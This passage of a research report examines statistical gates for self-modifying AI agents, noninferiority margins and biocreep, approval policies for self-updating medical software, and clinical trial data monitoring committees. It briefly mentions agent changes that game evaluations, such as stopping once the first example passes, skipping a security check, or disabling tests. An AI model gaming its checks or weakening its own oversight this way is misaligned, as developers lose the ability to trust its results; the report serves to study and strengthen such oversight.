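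For the coding agent, a 5% budget spread evenly over 100 rounds would start with the same allowance as an equal familywise split, so detecting a four-point improvement would again require about 1,890 tasks. That number would fall only after the system had found several changes that pass, reaching about 1,320 after nine acceptances.

TRUST also has a language model read each proposal and the earlier feedback, then recommend using more or less of the budget on the test. It does so before the gate receives any results, so bad advice can waste the budget without breaking the limit. In one setting, the final score was 44.9% with this advice and 43.8% without it, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure.

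The last component corrects for reused tasks. In the experiments, each test drew up to 40 tasks from the same pool of 200, so after ten rounds the tests had covered about 89% of the pool. TRUST requires stronger evidence when a task is likely to be a repeat. In the main comparison, the correction was set to allow for two points of bias. The proof assumes that a candidate that really loses ten points will still appear to lose at least eight on reused tasks.

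The results on those tasks cannot show whether this assumption is true, and Gao and colleagues do not offer a way to estimate the right correction. Their stress test shows how large the bias can get in bad conditions. They used a greedy gate, and they proposed and tested changes on the same 20 questions. The average gain reached 24.4 points on those questions, but on new questions it peaked at 5.1 points after the first round. By the tenth round, the agent was 2.2 points worse on new questions than at the start.

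### How TRUST compared with other gates

Gao and colleagues compared five gates on three benchmarks: HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles; DROP, which tests reading and simple arithmetic; and APPS, which tests programming. They used each benchmark with two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, for a total of six settings. They ran each gate for 30 rounds with five random seeds in every setting, and measured the results on 300 separate tasks.

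The averages over the six settings follow. A false acceptance here is any accepted change that did not raise the score on the separate tasks, even if its loss was within TRUST's tolerance.

| Gate | Final gain in points | False share of acceptances | Share of real improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% |
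| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% |

TRUST had the highest final score in four settings and the greedy rule in the other two. By a rough calculation, TRUST's average lead over the greedy rule is about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance, and its lead over PACE is about 2.6. TRUST's advantage over the greedy rule was clearer in stability. The largest fall in score during a run averaged 5.0 points under the greedy rule and less than 0.1 under TRUST.

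PACE and TRUST could miss most improvements and still finish with high scores because the researchers had planted serious weaknesses in the starting agent. In HotpotQA, for example, the agent's instructions were to answer every question with the first title on the page. Repairing a few of these faults produced most of the gain. An agent without obvious faults would leave fewer large improvements to make, so a gate that missed the small ones would lose more of the possible gain.

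The Statistical Gödel Machine had a very permissive error budget of 50% in this comparison, but its tests had only 40 tasks and used general-purpose bounds that are weak in small samples. By Wu and colleagues' Hoeffding formula, a candidate needed a measured gain of about 32 points to pass in the first round and 52 points in the last. The system's poor results therefore do not show that familywise limits are unworkable.

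TRUST's tolerance for losses seems to explain much of its success. The main comparison used a tolerance (ε) of ten points. When Gao and colleagues set it to zero on HotpotQA with DeepSeek, TRUST accepted no changes in any of the five runs. At five points the agent gained 4.9 points, and at ten it gained 11.6. At 15 points the gain was no higher, but 58% of the accepted changes were false. The main comparison therefore does not show how much of TRUST's advantage comes from limiting the share of accepted changes that are false rather than from tolerating losses.

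A ten-point tolerance with a 30% budget is a weak guarantee. On average, up to three in ten accepted changes could each lose ten points or more, and smaller losses would not count. In the APPS experiments, the greedy rule accepted a change instructing the agent to stop once its program passed the first example in the problem. The change raised the score on 40 validation tasks from 60.5% to 64.5%, but lowered the score on the 300 separate tasks from 75.1% to 67.0%. A true loss of eight points would be acceptable under TRUST's definition, but several such losses could add up to a large decline.

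### SEA

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a system called SEA that includes a familywise error budget. SEA keeps the underlying language model fixed but can change the agent's strategy instructions, tools and control code. Its gate for changes to the control code and settings builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine and uses anytime-valid tests.

SEA has its own open-ended schedule, in which the allowance for attempt k is proportional to 1/[k log²(k + 1)]. It divides this expression by about 3.39 to keep the total within the intended budget. Sengupta points out that an obvious version of the formula, which divides by 2, would make the total 1.69 times the budget, so a developer who intended a 5% limit would actually get one of about 8.5%.

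Each statistical method in SEA has a published proof, but the guarantee for the complete system is a conjecture because Sengupta does not prove that the methods are safe in combination when the agent influences its own data and tests.

The experiments provide almost no evidence about the control-code gate, since the full system ran with it switched off. This was because a round with the gate took about 90 minutes, while the other components together took about seven. On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the full system with GPT-5.5 solved 34, compared with 29 for a control with the same surrounding software but none of SEA's algorithms. With another model, GLM 5.2, the figures were 28 and 24.

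When Sengupta ran that gate by itself, it accepted no changes, so the agent kept the control configuration throughout. The agent still solved 36 tasks, seven more than the control, a difference Sengupta attributes to chance. That difference is larger than the five-task gain credited to the full system, and every result comes from a single run, so the full system's gain could also be due to chance.

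### Does a run need its own limit?

ZayxShawn, who created PACE, argues that a correction across rounds is unnecessary and too strict. The greedy rule's errors accumulate because its error rate on each candidate is so high, and a 5% limit on every decision already removes most of the problem. ZayxShawn also tested a version that limits the false discovery rate. At an error level of 1%, it missed the large planted improvement completely. With only 20 development tasks, it gained 41 points on average, while PACE gained about 58.

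The schedule δ/[k(k + 1)] can be used in an open-ended run because, unlike simple corrections, it does not require the number of tests in advance. The evidence on strictness is narrow, because it comes from one correction method and very small sets of tasks.

Wu, Gao, Sengupta, Cai and their colleagues all hold that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee that covers the whole run, because later versions inherit earlier mistakes. ZayxShawn accepts the arithmetic behind this view.

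Per-candidate limits have done well in experiments so far. PACE had a lower false share than TRUST, and in Wu and colleagues' simulations, fewer than 4% of runs had a false acceptance under a 5% limit per candidate. But those runs lasted only 30 or 40 rounds. If errors continued at the same rate, about half of 700-round runs would contain at least one false acceptance.

The extra protection is also practical when tasks are plentiful. With a 5% limit per candidate, the coding agent's betting test needs about 745 tasks to confirm a four-point gain. Splitting the familywise limit equally among candidates raises this to 1,890 tasks, about two and a half times as many, but reduces the expected number of false acceptances among 100 useless changes from as many as five to at most 0.05.

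A developer can also use both limits. Suppose 80 of the 100 changes are minor prompt edits and 20 affect tools or control code. The prompt edits could each have a 5% limit, while the other 20 share a 5% familywise budget and need about 1,490 tasks each. Testing all 100 changes would then take about 89,000 tasks, compared with 189,000 if they shared one budget. Up to four useless prompt edits might pass, and the planned comparisons with the original version on days 50 and 100 could reveal whether together they had done serious damage. The developer should sort changes by the harm they could do rather than by the file they alter, so a prompt edit that tells the agent to skip a security check belongs under the stricter limit.

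## Small losses that add up or hide in an average

Some changes are worth accepting even if they do not raise the agent's score. A shorter prompt might halve the cost of each task, and stricter file permissions might stop the agent from deleting a user's work. A gate that requires a higher score would reject both. A noninferiority test requires only that the candidate lose less than a stated amount, the noninferiority margin. It can therefore accept cheaper and safer versions, but the permitted losses can add up over a run, and an average can hide a large loss on one kind of task. The coding agent's figures are again hypothetical.

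### Testing whether a change is no worse

The null hypothesis in a noninferiority test is that the candidate loses at least the margin. Suppose the margin is 2 points, 20% of tasks are discordant pairs, and the gate allows a 2.5% chance of accepting a candidate that loses 2 points. With about 3,900 tasks, a candidate passes if its measured loss is below 0.6 points, and one that is exactly as good as the incumbent passes 80% of the time. The protocol's allowance of 0.05% raises the requirement to about 8,500 tasks. A simplification that changes few results needs fewer tasks, a quarter as many if only 5% of them are discordant pairs.

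Alibaba uses a check of this kind in a live product that answers sports questions. *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system turns recurring failures into edits to its prompts and skills. Because these edits accumulate, the system also tries to simplify itself, and a noninferiority check blocks simplifications that reduce performance too much. The system deactivates unused parts instead of deleting them, which makes mistakes easier to reverse.

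Drug researchers set two limits and use the smaller one as the margin, as Gladstone and Vach (2014) explain in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. The first is the largest loss that still preserves a chosen share of the standard drug's known benefit, typically at least half. The second is the largest loss doctors would accept in return for the new drug's advantages. If the standard drug cures 10 more patients in 100 than a placebo does, preserving half of that benefit puts the first limit at 5 percentage points. If doctors would give up only 3 points for fewer side effects, the margin is 3 points.

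The advantage used to justify a loss has to be real. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found no clear benefit in many of them, especially those comparing stents or valves from different manufacturers. A developer who accepts a 2-point loss in exchange for a cheaper agent should therefore measure the saving too.

Careless testing also does more damage in a noninferiority test than in a test for improvement. It tends to hide real differences between versions, so the gate rejects too much when it requires a gain and accepts too much when it only has to rule out a loss. *Through the looking glass* discusses the latter problem for drug trials. If half of the test tasks are so easy that both versions always solve them, a 3-point loss on realistic work looks like 1.5 points and falls within the margin.

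Mixing up the two arms has a similar effect. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring noninferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. For the coding agent, a bug that sent 10% of the candidate's tasks to the incumbent would raise that chance to almost 5%. European regulators suggest adding a placebo arm where that is ethical, to show that the trial can detect an ineffective treatment. A developer can do the same by including a version with a known fault and checking that the gate rejects it.

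### How permitted losses add up

If the gate accepts ten changes in a row under a 2-point margin, and each really loses 1.9 points, every change is within the margin but the agent ends up 19 points worse. An agent that solved 60% of its tasks would then solve 41%.

A test of 3,900 tasks would accept a 1.9-point loss only about 3% of the time, so accepting ten in a row is a worst case. Smaller losses are more likely to produce the same result. A change that loses one point passes about 29% of the time. If all 100 of the agent's changes lost one point each, the gate would accept about 29 of them and the agent would lose about 29 points. An error budget for the whole run would not help, because a loss within the margin does not count as a false acceptance. Losses within TRUST's ten-point tolerance do not count either.

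Drug researchers call this biocreep. In *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) describe it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the control in the next round of trials. Ralph D'Agostino and colleagues raised the concern in 2003. Worries in the US Congress later led the Government Accountability Office to study how the FDA had used noninferiority trials between 2002 and 2009.

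Gladstone and Vach examined the margins in 174 trials and simulated how well those margins would screen out worse treatments. They assumed that 69% of the treatments entering such trials were at least slightly worse than the standard one. With the margin and sample size of the median trial, 56% of those that passed would still be worse. The 56% figure depends on the assumed mix of treatments and counts any loss, however small. It is evidence that typical margins do little to screen out worse treatments, but not that medical care has declined.

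One remedy is to base the margin on the evidence that the older drug beat a placebo, and not just on its result in the latest head-to-head trial. *A victim of its own progress* recommends this for migraine drugs. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids the chain of comparisons. To find out how far doctors can shorten a treatment, it compares all the durations in one trial instead of testing each against the last one that passed.

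### Bio-creep in medical AI

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in software that updates itself under an FDA change plan. They judged diagnostic programs on sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the program identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears.

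An update is acceptable relative to an earlier version if it is noninferior on every measure and better on at least one. The noninferiority margin was 5 points for both measures, so an update that loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity is acceptable. If the next update gains 1.25 points of sensitivity and loses 2.5 points of specificity, it is also acceptable relative to the one before, but the program is now 1.25 points worse than the original on both measures.

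The study compared six policies. Blind approves every update and Fixed approves none. Reset compares each update with the latest approved version, and Baseline compares it with the original. The other two, BAC and BABR, require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. They test it against the oldest version first and stop at the first failure, so the extra comparisons do not use up more of the error allowance.

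BAC limits the bad approval count, which is the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window. An approval is bad if the update is unacceptable relative to any earlier approved version. The simulations allowed a count of 0.2 per window of 15 rounds. Once a test drops out of the window, its allowance becomes available again, so the policy can run indefinitely without running out. But this weakens the guarantee, because 200 rounds could contain two or three bad approvals.

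BABR instead limits the ratio of bad approvals to one plus the number of new benchmarks, which are approved versions that have beaten the previous benchmark with no margin for losses. It therefore allows more bad approvals when the system has made real progress. If the ratio counted approvals instead of benchmarks, a developer could easily exploit it by alternating between two versions that are each within the other's margin. BABR also limits the corresponding ratio for benchmarks chosen by mistake.

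The table gives specificity in three of the simulations, each of which the researchers ran 50 times. Sensitivity was always within half a point of specificity.

| Policy | Steadily worse proposals, final version | Proposals that rise and fall, final version | Large gains every round, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.7% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Blind | no better than guessing | 71.2% | 79.0% |
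| Reset | 71.9% | 80.1% | 77.0% |
| Baseline | 77.8% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| BAC | 78.1% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 78.2% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

When the proposals gradually got worse, Reset approved about nine updates and lost almost 7 points. The policies that looked further back approved about one update each and lost less than a point. Baseline compared proposals only with the original, so it could approve a version much worse than the current one if that version still beat the original. It approved 42 updates when proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and recovered.

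BAC and BABR did well in both situations, but they were slower to approve good updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current version, BAC's average over the run was 1.7 points below Reset's, although both ended at about 80%.

All these policies assume that how two versions compare does not change over time. In another simulation, every proposal was worse on average, but the lead alternated between proposals and approved versions as conditions changed. BAC approved some proposals while they were ahead and finished at 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for the original. When conditions changed but the ranking of the versions did not, BAC kept its error rate. Feng, Emerson and Simon recommend checking that rankings are stable before relying on either policy. They also suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with the automatic policy handling updates in between.

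### Testing every update on the same patients

Those simulations used new patients in every round, which a real developer may not have. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when every update is tested on the same dataset and the developer learns only whether it passed.

One simulation started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The simulated developer kept changing the model in whatever direction had last won approval, and each of 50 updates was tested on a test set of 100 patients. Testing each update at a 10% error level led to at least one bad update being approved 75% of the time. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. By the end, the tests showed a gain of at least 0.02, while the true AUC had fallen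 by 0.025 on average.

A valid correction has to cover every update the developer might have proposed after any sequence of approvals and rejections. With T updates, there are 2ᵀ − 1 possible tests. Dividing the error allowance equally among them is safe but strict. The researchers' better methods pass the error allowance of each approved update on to later tests and account for the similarity between successive versions' answers. All of them kept the error rate at 10%. In a second simulation with 15 mostly good updates, equal division approved two on average, while the best method approved 5.5.

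The best method requires the developer to describe in advance how the model would be updated if nobody looked at the test results. This suits a model that retrains on new data every month, but not a coding agent whose next attempt depends on its last failure.

Even the strict correction may be practical for the coding agent, however. With 100 updates and a 5% budget for the run, its betting test would need roughly 18,000 tasks to confirm a 4-point gain. All 100 tests could reuse those tasks, provided the gate revealed only whether it accepted or rejected each update. Using new tasks each time would require 1,890 per test, or 189,000 in total. With reuse, however, the agent would have to run far more often, because each test would involve nearly ten times as many tasks.

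### Fixes that break other tasks

A single score hides how many tasks a change fixed and how many it broke. In *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), AI optimizers edit the harnesses of coding agents. After each round, the optimizer receives a list of the validation tasks that its latest edit fixed or broke, and whether each fix or break held on a rerun.

The reruns matter because an agent's results vary even when nothing has changed. Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and it solves 50 on the first attempt. If the unchanged agent tries all 100 again, it will solve about 25 of the 50 it failed and fail about 25 of the 50 it solved. If a gate counted only results on the earlier failures, a useless change would appear to fix about 25 tasks.

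The proposer is poor at predicting what a change will break. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a model predicted which of 89 command-line tasks each of its edits would fix and which it would put at risk. The model correctly predicted 51% of the fixes, about five times the rate expected from random guessing, but only 11% of the tasks that broke, about twice the random rate. A gate therefore has to test a broad sample of tasks that worked before the change, not just those the proposer flags as risky.

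The rule that Cai and colleagues analyse, mentioned earlier, has two parts. Let Z be the share of tasks that the incumbent fails. The rule requires a minimum gain from those failed tasks and allows an average change of at most δ on the retained tasks, which are the ones the incumbent solves. In the worst case, all of that change is loss. The agent as a whole is sure to improve if

gain from failed tasks > (1 − Z) × δ,

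with the gain measured in points of the overall score.

If the agent fails 40% of its tasks and δ is 5 points, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. Out of 1,000 tasks, the agent solves 600, and the candidate could fail up to 30 of those. The candidate therefore has to solve more than 30 of the 400 tasks that the agent failed, an average gain of more than 7.5 points on those tasks. The actual test adds allowances for measurement error to these figures.

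The gate reruns both versions on every task it uses, because comparing a new attempt with a recorded failure would produce the false repairs described above. After each acceptance, the gate also needs new records, because the new version fails different tasks and was selected partly using the old records.

The limit on retained tasks takes many runs to check because gains and losses both count toward it. If two identical versions each solve a task half the time and the gate runs each three times, their measured success rates will differ by 31 percentage points on average. A 5-point limit is meaningful only with many more runs per task.

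In an experiment on Python data-science problems, an acceptance gate rejected many changes that may have been useful. Cai and colleagues generated 288 changes and aimed for a gain of at least 5 points from failed tasks, with a very loose limit of 50 points on losses from retained ones. The gate, which had only 48 validation tasks for each setting, accepted two changes. In later checks, between 26% and 39% of the changes from each of three generation methods appeared to meet the target, though these estimates were rough. Extra runs on one rejected change supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the tasks used for checking. The gate had measured a large gain from failed tasks for this change, but the lower estimate was 3.8 points, below the target of 5.

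### Why the rule stops working near the top

The performance ceiling mentioned earlier follows from the rule's allowance for losses. With ε as the combined measurement error, the rule can approve a change only while the agent's success rate is below

1 − (1 − Z) × δ − ε.

Suppose the agent solves 93% of its tasks, δ is 5 points and ε is 3 points. Only 7 points of improvement remain. The rule reserves 0.93 × 5 = 4.65 points for possible losses and 3 points for error, a total of 7.65, so even a flawless candidate would be rejected. With perfect measurement, no candidate could pass once the agent solved more than about 95% of its tasks.

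The alternative rule, which estimates each candidate's own losses, avoids this ceiling, but proof still takes more test runs as the remaining gap shrinks. Cai and colleagues show that, in the hardest cases, the minimum number of runs grows at least in proportion to one divided by the gap. Halving the gap from 4 points to 2 therefore at least doubles that minimum.

### Choosing what to compare with

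Comparing each candidate with the incumbent is enough if the gate accepts only proven gains. If the gate also accepts noninferior changes, it needs a reference that does not get worse over time. For the coding agent, the reference could be the best version so far. Each candidate would have to score no more than 2 points below that version, and would replace it as the reference only if proven better. The agent should then stay within about 2 points of its best version however many changes the gate accepts, apart from errors in the tests.

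This requires running a third version on each task whenever the incumbent is not also the reference, which increases the number of agent runs by half. Versions that are further apart also tend to produce more discordant pairs, and doubling the share of discordant pairs doubles the number of tasks needed. Even so, this takes far fewer runs than limiting the total loss by shrinking the margin. To keep the total loss over ten acceptances within 2 points, each acceptance would need a margin of 0.2 points and about 390,000 tasks.

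Safety metrics need their own margins, and even a small margin can allow a large relative increase. If the agent disables a test on 0.5% of tasks and each accepted change may add 0.2 percentage points, ten changes could raise the rate to 2.5%, five times the original. A fixed ceiling for every version, such as 0.7%, prevents this.

Groups of tasks need protection as well. A rule that allows an average loss of 5 points on retained tasks would permit a loss of 50 points in a group that makes up a tenth of them, such as all the tasks in one programming language. The developer can set a separate margin for each important group, but each added requirement causes some good changes to be rejected. A good candidate with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent group tests has only a 59% chance of passing all five.

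Cai and colleagues describe an alternative that does not require naming the groups. If the average loss over the worst-affected tenth of retained tasks is at most 5 points, then the average loss is also at most 5 points for any group that makes up at least a tenth of those tasks. In the worst case, this check takes about ten times as many tasks as checking the overall average.

A developer who compares candidates only with the incumbent should schedule comparisons with the original system by number of acceptances as well as by date. Under a 2-point margin, three noninferior changes could add up to a loss of almost 6 points. If that is the most the developer can tolerate, they should repeat the comparison with the original after every third such acceptance. They should also repeat it when combining edits that were tested separately. Zhou and colleagues point out that two edits that each help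 can conflict when they change the same rule for retrying a failed step.

Both versions have to attempt the same current tasks. In Alibaba's sports product, an unchanged agent's weekly accuracy fell from 88% to 75% in eight weeks as users' questions and the underlying data changed. A new version that scored 80% on the current questions would look like a failure compared with the original's old score of 88%, even though it would beat the original's current score by 5 points.

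## Who sees interim results in a clinical trial

The tests described so far assume that early results affect only the decision to accept or reject. In a clinical trial, the sponsor and doctors could also act on these results, often unintentionally, while still recruiting patients and recording outcomes. Trials with serious risks therefore usually restrict early results for each arm to a data monitoring committee (DMC) and the statisticians who prepare its reports.

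An outside advisory group proposed data monitoring committees to the US National Heart Institute in 1967, because people closely involved in a trial might not judge its early results objectively. The main US guidance today is FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). A 2024 draft, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, would replace it, but FDA still listed the 2006 version as final in September 2026.

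E20, the draft guideline on adaptive designs discussed earlier, also covers confidentiality. These documents are mostly recommendations. FDA requires a data monitoring committee (DMC) only for emergency research in which patients cannot give consent. In its 2024 draft guidance, FDA strongly recommends a DMC whenever patients risk death or serious illness, and notes that DMCs are increasingly used in smaller trials, early trials and trials for rare diseases.

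### From the hospital to the committee

Investigators, the doctors who run the trial at each hospital, record what happens to their patients. If an outcome needs judgement, such as whether chest pain was a heart attack, a separate endpoint committee may review the records without knowing which treatment the patient received. An independent statistical group then combines the outcomes with the list of which patient received which treatment and writes a report for the DMC.

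The report usually has two parts. The open part covers matters such as recruitment, dropouts and late paperwork, with both arms combined. The sponsor receives it and can pass relevant information to the investigators. The closed part compares the arms. Only the DMC and the statisticians who prepared this part see it. Meetings are divided the same way, so sponsors and investigators can attend the open session but leave before the DMC discusses the comparison.

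| Group | What it sees during the trial | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Open reports and the DMC's recommendations | Makes the final decisions |
| Investigators | Their own patients and whatever the sponsor passes on | Recruit and treat patients |
| Steering committee, if any | Results for both arms combined | Helps to manage the trial |
| Endpoint committee, if any | Patient records without the treatment | Decides which events count |
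| Ethics board | Usually only combined results | Reviews the risks to patients |
| Independent statistical group | Results for each arm | Prepares the closed report, without a vote |
| DMC | Results for each arm | Recommends continuing, changing or stopping |
| Adaptation committee, if any | Results for each arm | Recommends whether to make a planned change |

Combined results can still let a sponsor estimate how well each drug is working. Suppose 220 of the first 400 patients in the invented trial have recovered, and the sponsor knows that the standard drug works for about half of patients. The sponsor can estimate that 100 of the 200 patients on the standard drug recovered, and therefore 120 of the 200 on the new one. In the 2006 guidance, FDA advises sponsors to share even combined outcome data only with people who need it to manage the trial.

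Labeling the treatments "A" and "B" does not solve the problem either, and in the 2024 draft FDA treats such a comparison as unblinded. If one of the drugs is known to cause nausea, for example, a table of side effects will probably show which letter it is.

The committee needs to see benefits as well as harms. In the invented trial, 12 of the 15 patients who had a stroke were taking the new drug. That could justify stopping the trial if the drug treats a rash, but perhaps not if it prevents many more deaths than it causes. Some sponsors also have a safety team that compares side effects across several trials. Under the 2024 draft, that team should not see whether the drug works, because its job is to decide which risks to report to regulators.

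### What the charter fixes

A DMC works under a charter, which is a set of written rules that its members and the sponsor agree on. In the 2024 draft, FDA recommends having the charter in place before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient joins. The charter states which questions the committee will answer, which recommendations it can make, when it will meet, how many members must attend and who may enter each session. It also covers the planned analyses, conflicts of interest, and who can store or receive the reports.

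Most meetings end with a recommendation to continue the trial unchanged, which the committee can send to the sponsor in a single written sentence. If the committee wants a change, it should give its reasons but only as much data as the sponsor needs to decide. The sponsor can reject the recommendation. The committee keeps separate minutes for its open and closed sessions, and FDA may ask for both after the trial, along with the data behind each analysis.

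The committee can require less proof to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit, and FDA considers this usually appropriate. But checking repeatedly for harm also produces false alarms, so a committee with a low threshold will sometimes stop the trial of a safe drug.

### Independence and planned changes

FDA's advice on who should sit on a DMC is largely the same in both versions of its guidance. Members should not be investigators in the trial, since knowing the results might change how they recruit and observe patients. People with strong views about the treatments are usually poor choices. In the 2006 guidance, FDA asks sponsors to exclude people with serious conflicts of interest and disclose lesser conflicts to the rest of the committee. The 2024 draft is more specific about money. Apart from payment for committee work, members should have no continuing financial relationship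 with a commercial sponsor or its direct competitors.

The statisticians who prepare the closed report need similar separation. The 2006 guidance discourages sponsors from giving this work to their own employees but allows it if secure procedures keep the results from everyone else at the company. E20 recommends an outside group with no other role in the trial.

In an adaptive trial, someone must also decide whether to make a planned change, such as dropping one of two doses. FDA's 2024 draft lets sponsors give this decision to the DMC or to a separate adaptation committee. The DMC suits simple rules, such as stopping early for benefit. A separate committee can bring more relevant expertise to a complicated design and leaves the DMC free to focus on safety, but the two groups then have to share information. E20 instead expects the DMC to have all the expertise that the planned changes require.

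Whichever body decides should follow the existing plan. For example, a committee that has seen the drug work well in women but not in men should not propose restricting the trial to women unless the protocol already allowed for that. The FDA makes an exception for safety, so the committee may still recommend excluding patients at particular risk or lowering a dose.

### How leaks do harm without cheating

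Knowing interim results can change how people behave, even if everyone is honest. A doctor who hears that a drug looks disappointing may recruit fewer patients, and patients who hear it may stop taking their pills. According to E20, these effects are "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for".

Favorable interim results can do as much damage. Suppose patients in the control arm of the invented trial hear that the new drug is ahead, and 20% of them obtain it elsewhere. If it works as well for them as for the treatment arm, the control arm's recovery rate rises from 50% to 52%. The difference between the arms falls from ten percentage points to eight, and the trial's power falls from about 81% to 63%.

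Leaks also take away the sponsor's freedom to change its plans. Suppose another company publishes a study showing that a similar drug prevents hospital stays but not deaths. A sponsor that has not seen its own interim results can reasonably switch its main outcome from deaths to hospital stays. If it has seen them, nobody can tell whether it switched because of the other study or because its own drug was failing to prevent deaths. FDA therefore wants changes based on information from outside the trial to be proposed by the sponsor or steering committee rather than the DMC, which has seen the interim results.

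A planned change to a trial can reveal its interim results. Suppose the example trial will adjust its size halfway through to have 80% power if the true lead equals the one seen so far. A ten-point lead would require about 385 patients per arm and an eight-point lead about 605. If the sponsor announces a target of 605 per arm, anyone who knows the rule can work out that the lead was eight points. E20 suggests using only a few possible sizes, so that each size is consistent with a wide range of results. The sponsor can also keep the exact rule in a confidential appendix and tell hospitals only that recruitment will continue.

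The coding agent's protocol leaks a little information in this way. It stops a test after 700 tasks if the candidate is behind, so anyone who sees the test continue can infer that the candidate was not behind. If one in ten proposed changes is a real four-point improvement and the rest are useless, a change whose test continues past 700 tasks has about a 17% chance of being real, up from 10%.

### The LIGHT trial

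A trial of naltrexone-bupropion, a weight-loss drug sold as Contrave, shows how much damage a leak of interim results can do. Its maker, Orexigen, had to show that the drug did not greatly increase the risk of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease. In 2012 it began the LIGHT trial, which compared the drug with a placebo in about 8,900 overweight and obese people.

After a quarter of the planned 378 events, the trial had to rule out a doubling of risk, which would be enough for approval, and at the end it had to rule out a 40% increase. Nissen, Wolski and colleagues published the results in *JAMA* in 2016.

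| Stage of the trial | Events on the drug | Events on placebo | Risk on the drug relative to placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 25% of planned events | 35 | 59 | 0.59 |
| Between 25% and 50% | 55 | 43 | about 1.3 |
| Total at 50% | 90 | 102 | 0.88 |

The first analysis met its goal. It also seemed to show that the drug reduced cardiovascular risk by 41%, although the trial's designers had not planned to conclude this from so little data. The event counts give a z-score of about 2.5, whereas the error-spending function described earlier would require about 4.3 to claim a benefit after a quarter of the data.

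The FDA approved the drug in September 2014 but required a new cardiovascular trial because it thought too many people had already seen the interim results. Those results became public in March 2015, when Orexigen obtained a patent based on the apparent benefit and reported the data to investors. The drug was already on sale, so people in the placebo group could read that it might protect their hearts and ask a doctor to prescribe it.

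By the halfway point, most of the apparent benefit had disappeared. The academic researchers who led the trial recommended stopping it, and the sponsor agreed. Nissen and colleagues concluded that the drug's cardiovascular safety remained uncertain, because the trial ended before it could rule out a 40% increase in risk. A replacement trial, CONVENE, also ended early.

Early estimates often move by chance as much as this one did between the two analyses, so the swing does not mean that the leak changed patients' outcomes. Researchers keep early estimates confidential because of this instability. The main damage was that thousands of people took part in a trial that could no longer answer its question.

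### A conflict of interest in the Vioxx trial

Confidentiality does not help if the monitoring committee has a reason to favour the sponsor. In 1999, Merck was comparing its painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. By November, 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. The committee let the trial continue and asked Merck to plan an analysis of the heart problems.

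In 2006, the US broadcaster NPR reported that the committee's chair and the chair's spouse had owned about $73,000 of Merck stock. The chair also signed a consulting contract with Merck before the company published the results. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial found a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes.

This does not prove that money influenced the committee. The trial was testing whether Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems, a real benefit to weigh against the risk, and Merck argued that naproxen might protect the heart. But the stock made it impossible to be confident in the committee's difficult decision. Under FDA's 2024 draft, the consulting contract would also have been a problem if the chair signed it while still serving.

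### The case for giving sponsors some access

The people who know a drug best have often worked with its maker, and FDA acknowledges that too strict a definition of independence would exclude them from the committee. An independent committee may also misread the data because it does not know, for example, that one hospital recently changed its blood test. Open sessions let the sponsor and investigators supply that background without seeing the comparison between treatment groups.

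Committees can also be too slow. If the invented trial recruited ten patients a day, it would reach its halfway point, 400 patients, on day 40. A committee that needed six weeks to receive clean data and meet would give its advice on day 82, two days after recruitment ended. For short trials with serious risks, FDA suggests planned pauses or a single independent monitor who can act faster.

Some sponsors want limited access to plan, for instance, whether to build a factory. At a public meeting that FDA (2001) held on an earlier draft of its guidance, one speaker recommended telling such a sponsor only whether the trial's chance of success was above or below a threshold such as 60%. This reveals much less than a full report, but it still gives the sponsor some information about the interim results. In the invented trial, if the calculation assumed that the planned ten-point effect was real,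 an answer of "above 60%" halfway through would mean that at least about ten more patients had recovered on the new drug than on the standard one.

E20 allows some sponsor access, but only for a compelling reason stated in advance. The sponsor must limit access to a few people, keep them separate from those running the trial, and record who saw what. The 2006 guidance also recognises that a sponsor may need comparative safety data during some trials in which everyone knows which treatment each patient receives. These exceptions are reasonable, but LIGHT shows how hard it can be to stop a limited disclosure from spreading.

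### Do committees make good decisions?

Committees sometimes depart from the planned rule, and this can be the right choice. *Be skeptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects* (Wheatley and Clayton, 2003) describes a leukaemia trial that compared four courses of chemotherapy with five. Early results suggested that the fifth course cut the risk of death by about half. The monitoring committee thought this effect was implausibly large and let the trial continue, and by the end the benefit had disappeared.

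Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials*, a trade report on FDA's 2019 guidance, also notes that a committee's recommendations may deviate from the planned algorithm. Stopping a trial for benefit before it reaches the planned threshold adds false positives, but continuing a promising trial for longer does not if the final threshold already allows for the earlier looks.

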